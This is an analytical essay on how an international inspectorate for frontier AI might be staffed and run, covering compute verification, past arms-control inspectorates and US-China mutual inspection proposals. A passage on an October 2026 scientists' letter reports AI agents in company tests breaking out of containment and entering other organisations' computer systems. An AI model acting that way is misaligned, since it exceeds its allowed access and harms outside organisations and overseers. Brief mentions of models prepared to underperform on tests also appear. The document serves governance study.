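# Designing an International Inspectorate for Frontier AI

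## What AI inspectors would check, and the bodies that inspect today

An international inspectorate sends people into states to check whether those states are keeping an agreement. Inspectors have monitored nuclear material for more than half a century and chemical weapons since the 1990s. An inspectorate for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them) would check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit or monitor those models. No such agreement exists, and as of December 2026 no international body inspects frontier AI.

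Governments have started to ask for one. On 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked members of the United Nations to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China had signed, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A France-led declaration, which several governments and AI companies endorsed in November, is voluntary and deals mainly with sharing information about risks and serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology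 law scholar at the University of Ottawa, doubted its worth if there were "no people to do the follow-ups", in an interview for Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, describes at length how someone could check compliance with rules on AI, but expressly leaves out which organisation should do it. It is still the best place to start, because the checks required determine what sort of people an inspectorate would need.

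### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals begin with compute, the chips and processing that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that many chips are hard to hide. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good indicator, while code and data take up so little space that an inspector could miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore set their threshold for "large-scale" activity at thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. They add that a much higher threshold might be enough, since by early 2025 frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

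An agreement could cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It could limit a country's stock of AI chips or only require the country to register them. Other rules might require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and to delay release until they had dealt with the risk. States might also want each other's companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The hypothetical rules that Baker and colleagues list also include limits on military models and duties to share access with other countries.

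To check many of these rules, an inspector has to establish which models, data and code someone actually used, and then run the right test on them. Setting a sensible rule is a separate problem, because an inspector can confirm that a training run stayed below a numerical limit without learning whether the limit makes anyone safer.

### The jobs this would create

Baker and colleagues propose that inspection start with declarations. Companies and cloud providers would report which large clusters of chips they own and what they have used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Inspectors would then test whether the reports were true and complete.

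In a hypothetical case, a company declares one cluster of 20,000 chips and accounts for 90 days of its use, a total of 1.8 million chip-days. It says that a training run took 1.2 million of these and that serving customers took another 400,000. Inspectors would check whether the training run happened as described and whether the resulting model meets the rules. They would also need to ask about the 200,000 chip-days left unexplained, which equal about 2,200 chips running for the full 90 days, enough to fall within the RAND paper's definition of large-scale use. Chips sit idle and break down, so the gap proves nothing by itself. Finally, inspectors would need some assurance that neither the company nor its government is running an undeclared cluster.

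All four checks need to work, because a cheat will go for the weakest. Baker and colleagues put the overall chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of the weakest check, an approximation that ignores cheats who combine several small violations. If inspectors would expose a false training report nine times in ten but find a hidden data centre only three times in ten, a state bent on cheating would build the hidden data centre, and the overall chance of detection would be about three in ten. An inspectorate therefore could not make up for a shortage of people who find buildings by hiring more people who test models.

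Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states jointly monitor the entrances through which chips enter and leave, much as the United States and Russia watched the gates of missile factories. The paper rates this as highly feasible, in under two years. Inspectors might also install their own cameras inside to make sure that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. Joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk that someone improperly moves model weights out of the building.

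Some chips could record traces of what they have run. Inspectors could compare these with the declarations, or repeat part of a computation to see whether it gives the stated result. Proposals disagree about how much of this requires inspectors on site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a limited version in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous verification of chip use at declared clusters. Where existing methods could not rule out prohibited work, operators would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices would keep confirming that it stayed off.

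Testing models calls for different skills, such as judging whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon and noticing when a developer has prepared the model to do badly on the test. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, is meant to let an outsider run an approved test on a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has tried a version in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers could defeat the current versions. They also see a trade-off, because a fixed test can return little more than a pass or a fail, whereas people who probe a model over many rounds learn more, including things its owner wants to keep secret.

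Inspectors could also interview the many engineers involved in a large training run, which may reveal inconsistencies between their accounts. Interviews need no new technology, so an inspectorate could begin them almost at once. It is unclear how well interviews would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues do not cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but they think that staff could reveal whether a company follows security rules that affect daily work. That would give inspectors at least one way to check on the protection of model weights.

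Older inspectorates offer only a partial model for inspecting AI. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post from Uppsala University in Sweden, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. A chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the answer could change within 6 to 24 months as the technology advanced.

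### Three ways to supply inspectors

Arms control agreements have drawn on three sources of inspectors. One is party-on-party inspection, in which states send their own officials to check each other. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency that the United States set up for these inspections in 1988, which trained the American inspectors and later escorted Russian ones around American sites.

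In treaty-body inspection, an agreement creates a new organisation that employs the inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the standard example. Delegated inspection means giving the task to an existing outside body. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded eleven years earlier, the job of checking that members without nuclear weapons did not acquire them. For AI, the outside body might be a national testing institute or a private firm, including the kind of evaluator that has recently begun to work inside AI companies.

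*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts how often states have chosen each arrangement. It came out of a two-day online research sprint for arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students, held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which maintains a database of arms control agreements. The paper sorts 99 verification mechanisms (provisions for checking compliance) from agreements of 1959–2015 by who did the inspecting. One agreement may contain several mechanisms. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 percent) were party-on-party.

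Multilateral agreements were more varied. Chennery and colleagues classified 53 percent of the mechanisms in these agreements as party-on-party, 26 percent as carried out by a body the treaty established, and 21 percent as carried out by an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, give a single figure for "institutional" inspectors, 47.4 percent, compared with 4.9 percent in bilateral agreements. Both publications report 99 mechanisms, but one finds them in 31 agreements and the other in 33, and neither explains the difference.

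Chennery and colleagues identified 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, which applies when one state doubts another's compliance. Institutional bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13, but for only about a fifth of mechanisms of all kinds. This is the finding with the most bearing on AI. The team infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. That may be right, but 13 cases are few, and they count arrangements on paper, such as a right to demand inspections, which a state can leave unused for decades.

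The figures also don't show which arrangement an AI agreement should adopt. Almost all inspection in bilateral treaties is party-on-party, which is unsurprising because two states have little reason to set up an organisation to inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reason that hundreds of mutual inspections among many states would be too hard to coordinate, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Yet by Chennery and colleagues' count, party-on-party inspection still made up just over half of the mechanisms in multilateral agreements. The two teams give different advice based on the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, while Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories and prepare for an international body in the meantime.

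### The IAEA, the OPCW and the two commissions for Iraq

Four organisations supply most of the practical experience of international inspection. Two of them still operate.

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and limit its military use. Its inspectors are its own staff, recruited and trained under the Director General. They use measurements, cameras and visits to check what states declare. In 2024 the IAEA applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. AI inspectors would likewise find it harder to rule out undeclared activity than to check what was declared. The agency cannot punish states itself, but its board may refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

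States modelled the OPCW on the IAEA and set it up in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The convention forbids its 193 members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. According to Wasil and colleagues, the organisation supervises that destruction, makes routine inspections and investigates alleged violations. Its inspectors are international civil servants, who work for the organisation and not for their home governments.

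The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear part. The Council imposed the terms on Iraq instead of negotiating them as in a treaty. Inspectors had the right to move without notice, enter any site, copy records and take samples out of the country. Most were experts on loan from governments, which usually kept paying their salaries. The commission withdrew from Iraq in December 1998 and closed a year later, amid allegations that the United States had used it to spy on the Iraqi military.

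In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had much the same mandate. This time the Council required the staff to be international civil servants, and the UN employed them directly. Iraq refused to admit them until November 2002, when a further resolution gave them the right to interview Iraqi officials and scientists in private, wherever the inspectors chose. They left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, having found no usable weapons of mass destruction. The Council ended the commission's mandate in June 2007.

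## The case for a permanent international inspectorate

People who want a standing inspectorate for AI usually model it on the IAEA or the OPCW. Both employ their own inspectors and, unlike the two UN inspection commissions for Iraq, have no end date.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) brought the idea to a wide public. In this post, three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they expected the world eventually to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level. The authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. The founders wanted it to concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI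 may say, to individual countries. They did not discuss who the inspectors would be.

They suggested that companies begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and that individual countries then implement it. Some of both has happened. California and the European Union have imposed binding duties on developers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, and in September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The international agency has not been created, though scientists keep asking for one. In September 2024 a group of them proposed national AI authorities first and a new international body in the long run, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later the signatories of a call for "red lines" in AI wanted auditable verification and an independent body appointed by the parties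 to an agreement, according to Gizmodo.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks an international inspectorate would need access and credibility, as he explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025). Access means that inspectors know where the biggest data centres are, can go in to check that nobody is removing chips or carrying out model weights on a memory stick, and can audit the AI systems there against agreed standards. Credibility means that all or nearly all parties believe the inspectors know their subject and care only about establishing the facts. He expects rigorous procedures, professional norms and a highly international staff to give the inspectorate that credibility. Inspectors from a rival government could get the same access under a treaty, but they could hardly claim to be neutral.

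### The Uppsala design

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published a fuller design for a purpose-built inspectorate, which they favour over handing AI to the IAEA. Its institutional form would follow the OPCW's, especially in how it involves industry. Its approach to detecting violations would draw on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, whose worldwide monitoring system has 337 facilities.

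The first layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that runs continuously. Its staff would collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud AI services, along with any readings that data-centre operators volunteered. If exporters reported shipping 50,000 chips to a country whose declared clusters held 30,000, the network's analysts would want to know where the other 20,000 went. Pairing a permanent body with permanent sensors has precedent. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to each other.

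Electricity use is a poor indicator, as Baker and colleagues warned, and an operator with something to hide would not volunteer its readings. Export records look more useful, although they miss chips that a country makes itself or smuggles in.

On-site inspection is the second layer. Inspectors would visit when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked them to, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

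The third layer is a challenge inspection that no state has to request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states hold back from requesting one when a great power backs the suspect. Under their design, an unexplained pattern in compute use would trigger the inspection automatically.

Letting a monitoring network trigger inspections would spare governments from accusing one another, but someone would have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. If the network watched 500 clusters and wrongly flagged one in a hundred of them each month, inspectors would have 60 false alarms a year to investigate. A higher threshold would reduce that number but make it easier for a careful cheat to avoid detection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. Negotiating the threshold would probably be hard, since each government could work out which of its own sites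 a given threshold would flag.

The inspectorate would operate alongside states' own surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to keep using satellites and intelligence services, and they want a treaty that leaves this surveillance unobstructed. All ten clauses in their database that protect it come from bilateral treaties, so including one in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

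### Why states might want a standing body

The first argument for a standing body is that it reduces the number of inspection relationships states must negotiate and schedule. If 100 states wanted assurance about large data centres in ten of them, and every state inspected every host itself, each host would receive teams from 99 governments, making 990 relationships in total. A common inspectorate would need only ten, though this advantage disappears when there are few parties.

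A common inspectorate would also serve states that have no testers of their own. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main laboratories. He sees no reason why the other 191 members of the UN should go without that assurance. Because the tests are voluntary, the two governments get only as much assurance as the companies allow, but that is still more than other states have.

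The history of Iran's nuclear programme gives some support to the Uppsala argument that a neutral body's findings are hard to dismiss. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, remarked that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. The United States and Israel still apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to inspect than a plant full of centrifuges. Brundage expects AI to have a similar "last mile" that is hard to verify. Keeping track of the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, since each costs billions of dollars, but finding out whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research may not be. The inspectorate's neutrality would also depend on a director who could withstand pressure from powerful states.

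Permanent staff can also build up expertise if they stay, because people who have inspected fifty data centres know what an ordinary one looks like. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the rule for a loss of expertise that an AI body should avoid. AI companies would also outbid an inspectorate for many of the same people. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University paper, pointed out that safety expertise is concentrated in a few private companies, mostly American, and that this limits what the UN can regulate. A standing body could slowly correct the imbalance, but it would start with less expertise than the companies.

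### Judging models instead of weighing uranium

The same UN University paper concluded that nobody could "copy-paste" an existing institution to deal with frontier AI. The most obvious difference is that nuclear inspectors track a physical material, so they can measure how much enriched uranium a plant holds and compare it with the plant's records. Code cannot be weighed, and a cluster of chips has many lawful uses.

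Brundage replies that inspectors can track AI chips. He thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there are nine nuclear powers, perhaps soon ten, but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. The comparison between suppliers and governments is uneven, but the underlying point seems sound. An inspectorate that could monitor what leaves a handful of factories would have a good idea of how many chips to look for. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one at a time for possible use on AI.

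Counting chips answers only part of the objection, because it cannot show whether a model is dangerous. To determine that, the inspectorate would need people who can test models, and the OPCW offers little guidance on how to test them.

Chemical weapons inspections also offer little guidance on keeping procedures up to date. The procedures of 1997 largely still hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI protocols to need continuous revision. A permanent technical staff could probably do this better than a team that states assemble for each inspection, but it would need the authority to change its methods without every member's approval. Governments would then be agreeing to let inspectors into their most valuable data centres under rules that nobody had yet written, and some would surely refuse.

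Speed also matters after a violation. Brundage recalls that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a "breakout time" of about a year between deciding to build a weapon and having one, which left time to negotiate. He writes that the interval might be hours or even seconds for some specific but important changes in AI, while the most dangerous activities might still take months. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help human inspectors keep pace, but admits nobody knows how feasible that is.

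### When a state refuses to comply

Critics of the IAEA analogy raised a different objection within weeks of OpenAI's proposal. Quartz cited North Korea as a reason to doubt that a similar body would control AI, since the country joined the IAEA in 1974, left in 1994 and has expelled its inspectors. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the model had already failed. Sceptics could now cite more recent cases.

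*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines three cases in which a state was accused of violating an arms control agreement. Iran started a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. Whistleblowers exposed it, IAEA inspectors confirmed a violation, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it two years later. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council took no stronger measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. As of that November, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

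Despite these cases, Wasil still sees value in the two organisations because inspectors supply facts that governments can act on, as they did in the long series of IAEA reports and briefings on Iran. He expects compliance to vary with politics, and he would judge an AI agreement by whether it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems. Brundage holds that an IAEA for AI may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient. He thinks its main benefit would be to assure competing countries that everyone was meeting at least a basic standard, so that none felt pushed to abandon caution.

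That reply is good where states want to comply and merely distrust one another, but much weaker where a state means to cheat. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and each can veto any Security Council measure against itself. If an inspectorate caught either of them cheating, it could publish its findings, but other governments would have to decide on their own how to respond. In the Iranian case, whistleblowers also exposed the programme before inspectors found it, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on such people too.

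### What scientists and the UN have asked for

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body on AI. AI agents being tested at several companies had recently broken out and entered other organisations' computer systems. The letter's recommendations fall short of the inspectorate suggested by the Reuters headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

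The scientists want companies to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet at first. They also want an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access and to record containment failures. Developers would report these failures to the body, which would eventually publish them. As quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the recommendations do not mention inspectors or a right to enter a company. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the body's work to the way the aviation industry learns from accidents, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

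A registry of this kind would depend on companies to report their own failures. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A less scrupulous developer could have kept quiet, and the registry would catch that developer only if someone from outside read the logs.

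The leaders behind the September call went further than the scientists by proposing an institution that would also "enable verification". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Enabling verification could mean employing inspectors or recognising tests that national institutes carry out. The leaders created no agency and set no thresholds, and the original signatories did not include Britain, France, the United States or China, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and pointed to the IAEA for verification.

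The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence and in September published a brief on the loss of human control. It also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to meet in May 2027, where governments can discuss rules. The dialogue may matter most to the 118 countries that, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025), belonged to no significant international AI governance initiative.

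Neither the panel nor the dialogue inspects anything. Accascina observed in mid-2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that no international arrangement existed for evaluating training runs. He would start with a small standing evaluation unit, which the UN could assemble from existing resources such as its International Computing Center. The unit would invite laboratories to offer it the same voluntary agreements they have with the British and American governments.

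Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in a permanent inspectorate. He is encouraged by the IAEA, which opened only four years after 1953, when Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to cooperate. The precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because the two superpowers kept their own weapons programmes closed to the agency, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the laboratories of the two leading powers.

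## The case for the United States and China inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union kept the IAEA out of their weapons programmes but eventually let each other's inspectors live beside their missile plants. Some researchers expect the United States and China to treat AI inspections the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is based on that expectation. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted it in November 2025. They assume that each government would suspect the other of hiding chips and would insist on verification based on its own analysis.

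The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to accept each other's inspectors. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so policing a complete test ban required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty to accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

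### What the inspectors at Votkinsk could see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which placed the resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah, went much further. Both plants had produced missiles, or missile parts, that the treaty banned. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. About thirty Americans lived at Votkinsk at a time to make sure that no SS-20s left the plant.

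They did this from the gate, where they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the plant. The United States could therefore check what it most needed to know, while the Soviet Union kept its production lines private. This narrow but thorough access is common when states inspect each other. In the Uppsala database, Chennery and colleagues found that party-on-party inspectors tend to examine particular items in depth, whereas institutional inspectors get access to wider areas.

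Gate inspection works for missiles because inspectors can identify them by size and weight. It could also be used to count AI chips, but it would reveal little about what the chips are doing. The MIRI researchers think that instruments outside a data centre could provide some clues by measuring its electricity use, heat and network traffic. For reasonable assurance, they would probably want cameras, monitoring mechanisms on the chips and inspectors inside the building. The United States and China would have to give each other more access than the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and in Utah.

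The INF inspections, including those by resident inspectors, ended on schedule in 2001. The treaty itself had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

### An agreement run by two governments

MIRI's draft would impose far tighter limits than most proposals. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation), allow runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the 10²⁴ limit. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft's inspection arrangements are still worth studying, because two governments could adopt them with much looser limits.

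Article III would put an Executive Council in charge, at first made up of the United States and China. Other powerful states might join later. The council would decide by consensus, so either government could block any new measure. It would also set the budget, and each member would have to pay an assigned share.

A Coalition Technical Body would sit under the council, with seven divisions, including separate ones for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and gathering information. The council would appoint its Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them early. In an emergency the Director-General could change a training threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

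Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai planned a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP. The run would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips about five weeks. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. China would have to report the run in advance and hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. Staff of the technical body would examine the data under supervision. On site, inspectors representing the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both sides would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw something alarming.

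Members would have to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s into declared facilities within 120 days and accept continuous on-site verification there. The researchers expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

More sensitive facilities, including data centres that belong to armies or intelligence agencies, could have more automated inspection and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Probably neither government would sign without this exception, but it would weaken inspection where a government could most easily hide a project. The researchers also worry that members might see unequal rules as unfair.

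### Who the inspectors would be

The draft contains no number of inspectors, pay scale or nationality quota. It also leaves open whether the people watching the chips day to day would work for the technical body or for a national government.

Three jobs would clearly go to Americans and Chinese. They would approve training runs, as in the Shanghai example, and interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. The two governments would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies. Any other member state would get a representative in the division that controls research and defines what scientists may work on.

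The interviews look like the weakest of these arrangements. The number of people to question seems manageable, since the researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But the draft would let a scientist's home government oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct. UNMOVIC, by contrast, could question Iraqi scientists in private. With Chinese officials in the room, a Chinese engineer would be unlikely to tell an American interviewer about a secret project, and an American engineer might be just as guarded in front of American officials.

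Article X is the main provision that allows for distrust. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort that builds on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Each government could then reach its own conclusion from the same records.

That rule is hard to reconcile with another part of Article X, which would have the technical body run a confidential channel for whistleblowers and protect their identities. An engineer who reported a hidden Chinese data centre would be reporting it to an organisation obliged to share all its information with Beijing. The draft does not specify which duty would prevail. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that would help only those able to leave the country.

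### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have actually agreed to much less. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

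On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

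In his speech at the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A treaty between two countries might not count as "globalist", but a limit on training would certainly be a form of control. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In the remarks it reported, he did not offer to slow China's own AI development. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

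None of the commitments reported so far gives either country the right to inspect anything in the other. But they resemble the early steps in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, which sketches how the two countries might work up to a treaty. The countries would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, make regular disclosures about the most consequential systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together only after these steps. By December 2026 the two countries had a channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions, but had announced no plan to disclose their systems or training runs to each other.

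### Why a bargain between two rivals could work

Under a bilateral deal, Washington and Beijing would not need to agree on a neutral director or on how many posts each of a hundred countries should get. If either expelled the other's inspectors, its own would be expelled too, so each would have a reason to let the arrangement continue. Rivals have done this outside the Cold War too. Argentina and Brazil check each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency.

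The two governments could also start with less than a halt. The article in War on the Rocks examines a deal in which both would declare training runs above a certain size and allow monitoring of them, with no limit on what they built. Laboratories and cloud providers would have to produce records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, ask for managed access, meaning a visit with negotiated limits on what inspectors see. Each country would gain some warning of what its rival was about to do.

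Whether this bargain appeals to both sides depends on how much they think a lead is worth. If neither expects a small advantage to last, both benefit from fewer surprises. A country that expects its lead to become permanent would lose by warning its rival, though the rival would welcome the warning. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence. A government that believes this, and thinks the lead will be decisive, has little reason to admit Chinese inspectors.

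Bilateral arrangements also break down over unrelated disputes. The United States and China have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which relayed a report by the South China Morning Post. A similar suspension of AI inspections would do more damage. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth during a twenty-month suspension. A ban on research might slow that decline, but without inspectors nobody could be sure that the ban was being followed.

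### Disputed accusations and excluded states

Mutual inspection is weakest when one side accuses the other of cheating. If American inspectors reported a secret training run in China, Beijing could call the report propaganda, and Washington could do the same if the roles were reversed. States seem to have anticipated this problem, since they assigned most of the challenge inspections in the Uppsala database to institutions.

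MIRI's draft deals with only part of this problem. A team acceptable to both the accuser and the accused would carry out any challenge inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The council would presumably need the same consensus to declare that one of them had broken the agreement.

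Article XII would nevertheless let a member act on "credible evidence" of a violation. The member should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the other country's AI hardware, and the council would review the action afterwards. The two governments could therefore be deadlocked over the facts, with nobody independent of both able to settle the question, while one prepared an attack based on its own inspectors' report.

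Other countries would have less say than the United States and China but would carry many of the same obligations. A French laboratory planning the same run as the one in Shanghai would also need American and Chinese approval, but France would have no right to approve American or Chinese runs. If the Netherlands and Japan joined, ASML could not ship a chipmaking machine to a Japanese customer unless the United States and China both consented. Other members could request challenge inspections and suggest amendments, but the council would decide on both.

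Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would be harder still. The researchers suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. But Taipei would have good reason to refuse, because Beijing would have a veto over the technical body's decisions, which it does not have over the IAEA's.

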